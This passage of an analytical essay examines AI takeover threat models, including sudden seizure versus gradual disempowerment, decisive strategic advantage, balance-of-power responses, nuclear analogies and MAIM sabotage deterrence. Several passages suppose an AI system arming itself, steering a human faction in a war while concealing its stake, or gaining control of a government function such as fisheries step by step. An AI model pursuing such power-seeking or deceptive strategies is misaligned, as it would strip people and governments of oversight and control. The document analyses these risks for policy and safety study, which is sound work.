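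The table leaves out how people might respond. If an AI system bought weapons, they could cut off its electricity. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI system would have fewer enemies if it cooperated with its owners instead of rebelling. They therefore expect a superintelligent system to arise more easily from a military project, in which people give it weapons and help it improve. Such a system would have military power because people delegated it, and at first the more immediate danger might be how those people used the system.

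The argument is most convincing when applied to several AI systems of similar strength that can't trust one another and no longer need people. It doesn't show that every AI system with worldwide aims would arm itself.

### Sudden seizure and gradual transfer

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in cultural life. If AI takes over more of these roles, the incentive to serve people weakens. Businesses and governments might keep handing tasks to AI anyway, because those that refused would fall behind.

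If each year people hand AI systems a tenth of the decisions they still make, after twenty years they will make only 12 percent of the decisions they made at the start, without a dramatic change in any single year. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher who has modelled such a process, says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that it might feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier.

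| | Sudden seizure | Gradual transfer |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An AI system acts on its own plan | People hand over tasks to save money or effort |
| What the AI needs at first | Enough power to overcome resistance | Only the ability to do the tasks |
| Role of human workers | The AI must replace them or make them obey | Employers replace them one job at a time |
| When people can stop it | While they can still cut off power and supplies | While they still have the skills and authority to take the tasks back |

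A gradual transfer avoids many of the problems that make a sudden seizure difficult. The AI doesn't need a hidden plan, and it doesn't have to steal money or build a secret army, since people give it budgets and equipment. But if AI systems ended up with most of the world's budgets and equipment, they might not pursue a single plan, because many different systems could be working for different owners.

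*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled before robots could repair power lines, electricians would still have a lot of bargaining power. People might also vote to tax AI companies and share out the money, although Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would become less responsive to voters.

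Oil-rich countries provide some evidence about how governments behave when they need their citizens less. Many have been authoritarian, but Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. It already had strong institutions, which suggests that what people secure before the transfer matters. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

The two paths could also combine, since each task people hand over could make a later seizure easier. A contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks either path could lead to human extinction, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*.

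In the fishing ban example, governments might let an AI system forecast fish stocks at first, then set quotas, and later issue licences and direct the patrols. After fifteen years, it could close the seas to fishing by refusing to renew any licences. Ministers could overrule it in the first year by asking their own fisheries experts to take over, but by the fifteenth they might no longer have any.

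## Resistance from rivals and the limits of domination

If most governments let an AI agent run their fisheries, a few could still keep their own ministries and boats. If the agent then banned fishing, these rivals would profit by continuing to fish, because fish would be scarcer and more expensive. They could ruin the agent's plan even if they were weaker than it, as long as stopping them took more resources than the ban was worth.

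### Strength with and without opponents

A decisive strategic advantage has to be large enough to overcome everyone who resists. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that how large depends on the agent's situation, since technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the agent might have to withstand every existing and future attack.

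An agent that fully used such an advantage could create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His paper *What is a Singleton?* explains that a world government is only one kind. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but they may be good, bad or neutral.

Bostrom has a second, much lower standard, the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of his chapters, a set of capabilities passes this threshold if a patient agent that had no opponents and was careful about risks to its existence could use them to take over much of the accessible universe. Human intelligence seems sufficient to pass it.

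An agent with no opponents has a large advantage because it can take its time. If its economy grows by 1 percent a year, it will be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. But if a rival starts with an equally large economy that grows by 2 percent a year, the agent's economy will be only half the size of the rival's after 70 years. An AI system could therefore pass Bostrom's lower threshold and still be far too weak to take over a world full of other agents.

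*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more practical test of a decisive advantage. The agent must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop more, and it must plausibly be willing to do so. By this test, a weapon that a government would never use gives it no decisive advantage. The test seems right for predicting what the government will do this year, but its rivals have to consider who might control the weapon next.

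### What rivals can do

| Response | Example from the fishing ban | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Arming | Build warships to escort trawlers | Takes years and may alarm neighbours |
| Allying | Pool several countries' fleets | Each member would rather let the others fight |
| Copying | Build similar patrol boats and satellites | Needs access to the designs and the means to build them |
| Sabotage | Disable the agent's satellites | The agent can repair them or retaliate |
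| Preventive attack | Destroy patrol ships in the shipyard | Starts the war that the rivals wanted to avoid |

Copying the leader can be a rival's cheapest response, because the leader has already paid for the failed experiments. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes a "rubber band" pattern in which openly available AI models have repeatedly caught up with the leading ones within months. It says the pattern's future depends on whether companies find ways to stop others from imitating their models.

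In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, within six to 18 months. He adds that they would have less computing capacity to run such a model. A rival that copies the agent's software still needs enough machines to use it on the same scale.

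### Do states unite against the strongest?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will resist any state that threatens to dominate the others. In 1979, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that secondary states, if free to choose, join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them. States can also balance by building up their own forces. Coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany, which fits the theory.

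Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East and concluded that states ally against the countries that threaten them most, not just the strongest ones. A powerful country frightens others more if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive aims. This would help explain why many countries allied with the United States after 1945 instead of against it.

Other scholars object that states often side with the strongest power, a choice they call bandwagoning. Randall Schweller argued in 1994 that many states do this for profit. Italy, for example, joined Germany's war in June 1940, when France was close to defeat and Mussolini hoped to share in the gains.

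When a country changes sides, the gap between the sides shifts by twice that country's strength, because one side loses it and the other gains it. Suppose the agent has a strength of 40 and three rivals have 25 each. Together the rivals have 75 and can resist. If the agent wins over one of them, its side has 65 against 50, and the remaining two have a reason to make their own deals.

The longer historical record counts against the simple theory. In 2007, William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had earlier formed alliances against Qin, but it repeatedly broke up these alliances with bribes and separate deals.

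Jack Levy and William Thompson found in 2010 that European great powers tended to ally against the strongest land power but not against the strongest sea power. A navy can hurt a country's trade but can't occupy its capital. The fishing agent might therefore provoke less resistance than a conquering army would, unless other countries expected it to go beyond patrol ships.

An AI system might also avoid becoming the obvious target. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover could look like a world war between human factions, with the system advising one of them. The other factions might then balance against its human ally without realising that the system would benefit from that ally's victory. This is possible in principle, but the system would have to keep its influence over the ally after the war.

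### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's work, treats this monopoly as a chance to create a singleton. The United States could have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive war, as did the mathematician John von Neumann.

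In 1946 the United States tried a more peaceful approach with the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international agency in control of atomic energy. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their veto over punishments for violations. The Soviet Union objected because the United States and its allies could have outvoted it.

The American nuclear monopoly was limited in practice. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and it had to assemble each one before use. In May 1949, a secret American study, the Harmon report, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it concluded that the attack alone was unlikely to make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

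The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington little control over Soviet behaviour. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet support, and the Soviet Union began to blockade West Berlin that June. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but the blockade lasted almost a year, during which the western allies supplied the city by air. American atomic bombs may have discouraged an attack on the airlift, though it is hard to know whether Stalin wanted to attack it.

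Restraint only partly explains why the United States did not establish a world government. The Harmon report suggests that the country did not yet have a decisive advantage, at least with the bombs and aircraft it had chosen to build. Moral objections and the expected toll also mattered, and they continued to matter in the 1950s, when the American arsenal was much larger. President Eisenhower rejected a war of this kind because "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

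Bostrom, as Dialogue Review presents him, thinks an AI system might have fewer reasons to hold back than people and governments do. One of their reasons is that they tend to avoid large gambles. Suppose an agent controls 40 percent of the world and can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining all of it or losing everything. An agent that values each percent equally should accept, because the gamble would leave it with 50 percent on average. If it instead values its holdings by their square root, it should refuse, because keeping 40 percent is worth about 6.3 (√40) and the gamble is worth only 5 (half of √100).

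Bostrom also thinks a single AI system wouldn't face splits among its supporters, and that advanced technology could make a takeover less destructive. Such a system could act differently for these reasons, depending on its goals. A system whose main goal was to keep one laboratory running would have little to gain from risking a takeover. If a system were made up of many copies, they might also disagree with one another.

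Ferguson compares the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly, though he calls the analogy imperfect. He worries that China might act before the United States can use its lead, perhaps by asserting a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. That could let Beijing take control of the island's chip factories without an invasion. He doubts that today's American leaders would reassure China as much as Truman's restraint should have reassured Stalin.

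His comparison is also some evidence against his fear, because the Soviet Union did not attack first when it was behind, but used spies and its own scientists to build a bomb. However, it couldn't have reached the American bomb factories, whereas Taiwan is close to China. The most important difference may be that China already has nuclear weapons and advanced AI of its own. An American lead in AI would have to overcome both, while Truman faced a rival with neither a bomb nor long-range missiles.

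### What it would take to escape nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works if a country can absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable harm in return. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* divides this into several conditions. Leaders must survive and be willing to retaliate, enough weapons must survive, and those weapons must be able to reach something the attacker values. To overcome deterrence, an attacker has to prevent at least one of these conditions from being met.

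Destroying most of a rival's nuclear weapons isn't enough to rule out retaliation. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, each with a 5 percent chance of surviving a first strike, and missile defences stop 90 percent of the survivors. On average, one warhead gets through. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one hit is about 63 percent. To reduce it to 10 percent, the defences would have to stop about 99 percent of the survivors. In reality the chances are linked, since an attacker that fails to find a submarine leaves all the warheads on board intact.

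*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military dominance that AI might make possible. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals by non-nuclear means while their nuclear forces remained intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove rivals' ability to retaliate. The paper suggests that AI could do this by helping to find submarines and mobile launchers, or to build defences that stop nearly every missile.

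*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the disagreement over such claims. Fearon, whose bargaining model explains how rational governments can end up at war, thinks these approaches could fail against countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to wipe out the leader's advantage.

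Fearon's objection is persuasive for a gradual advance that rivals can watch, because a country with nuclear weapons needs only a few of those weapons to survive an attack. It is weaker for a sudden, secret advance. Even then, the attacker would have to build the new equipment and trust it to work the first time, since it couldn't rehearse a full attack on another country's arsenal.

An AI system might care less than a government about losing cities, but losing them would still damage its plans as long as it needed their power stations and people. A system that no longer needed them would be harder to deter.

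Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could cause a war. A government that thinks it might lose its weapons has a reason to use them early or to let machines decide when to launch. A small improvement in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without bringing anyone close to dominating the world.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if a state sought dominance through AI, rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

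According to this argument, rivals have a reason to interfere with a state's attempt to build a superintelligent system even if they disagree about what would go wrong. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could threaten everyone else. A state that expects interference should therefore give up the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM could be stable but would need careful maintenance. They recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens there. These measures are meant to reduce the chance that limited sabotage leads to a major war. Alongside deterrence, they propose keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making countries more competitive, for example by producing chips at home.

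Governments have considered attacks to stop rivals from building nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials discussed crippling China's programme, but the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

To stop a dangerous project, a rival has to notice it, decide to act and succeed in time. If the chances of these steps were, hypothetically, 70, 60 and 80 percent, the rival would stop the project about 34 percent of the time. If success is worth 100 units to the state running the project and the attempt uses up 10, the state's expected gain is still about 56. The chance of being stopped would have to exceed 90 percent before the state expected a loss.

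This is a major difference from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to take away far more than the attacker hoped to gain. A rival could add further punishment to its threat of sabotage. If every sabotage attempt also brought harm of 300 to the state running the project, even a 34 percent chance would be enough to deter that state. But this added punishment would move MAIM closer to an ordinary threat of war, which is hard to make believable.

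Judging when to act may be the hardest part for rivals. Rendall and colleagues say that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A state that acts too early may attack an ordinary commercial project, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. Frequent false alarms would also weaken deterrence, because developers could no longer avoid attack by showing restraint.

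Sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme. An AI project could likewise move to hidden or better-protected sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere.

MAIM is most convincing while AI development depends on a few large data centres that rivals can identify, and both sides would rather stop than risk losing control. It is less convincing as a description of a stable system that already exists, because states may be able to damage each other's projects without having agreed, even tacitly, on which projects would justify an attack.

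### Leaders, laggards and middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what countries might do if AI progresses quickly and they fail to coordinate. It forecasts a race between the superpowers to build systems that would give one of them an overwhelming advantage. It predicts that, if such systems are possible, the race will end in one superpower's domination of the world, a major war, or a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

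A country leading the AI race can speed up to secure its position, but this makes its rivals more likely to attack. A superpower that has fallen behind can try to catch up, and may consider a preventive attack if it expects to lose. Middle powers can't win the race or stop it alone. If they rely on a friendly superpower, they need it to win without a devastating war, keep control of its AI and then respect their independence. If each of these has an 80 percent chance, all three would happen about half the time.

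These outcomes follow from the assumption that countries don't cooperate, so they may not apply if countries do. Middle powers might help arrange inspections or withhold something the leaders need, such as chipmaking machines. The paper treats international coordination as the alternative to the race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can sometimes be in a superpower's own interest. A small example with made-up values shows how. Suppose a race creates a 50 percent chance of losing control, which leaves everyone with nothing:

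| | The other side stops | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60 | 5 |
| Race | 50 | 25 |

Each entry is the expected value to the side choosing the row. Each side does better to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Both would therefore want a moratorium they could verify, and neither would want to stop alone. If the chance of losing control were only 10 percent, racing alone would be worth 90, and each side would prefer to race whatever the other did.

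Each government's fear of losing control therefore matters, as do its beliefs about the others. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American programme that assumes China is already racing could give China a reason to start.

### Leads that are hard to measure

Turchin points out that an agent may have a decisive lead without being able to know it. The lead depends on what the agent's rivals can do, and they have good reason to hide their weaknesses. In November 1947, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to exist, although the first Soviet test was still almost two years away.

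Suppose an agent would gain 100 from a successful attack but lose 1,000 if its rival had a hidden reserve. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of a hidden reserve is below about 9 percent. A rival with no reserve can therefore protect itself by convincing the agent that there is a one-in-ten chance it has one. The agent would need very good information about its rivals before it could safely use its lead, and trying to get that information might alert them.

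An agent can also believe it still has a lead after losing it. In July 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one the following month. With AI, a cyberattack might secretly compromise one side's forces, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that uncertainty about what superintelligence can do may disappear only after relations have broken down or someone has created a system that people can't control.

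The speed of progress changes what a lead in time is worth. If capability doubles every D months, an agent that is L months ahead has an advantage of

2^(L/D)

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 6-month lead | Advantage from an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | About 262,000 times |

The last figure assumes that growth stays this fast for 18 months, which shortages of chips or electricity might prevent. An AI system that is 64 times as capable on some measure also doesn't give its owner 64 times as many ships. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that current methods will take months or years to go from roughly human-level to strongly superintelligent AI. At that pace, several projects could advance together, making a decisive lead less likely than if the change took hours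 or weeks.

A small company would need an enormous jump in productivity to dominate the world through its own output. In KatjaGrace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. A sudden change in what is valuable could have a larger effect. If AI research became far more important than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. But Christiano thought this could happen only if most of the world didn't see the change coming, since others could otherwise invest in the same research first.
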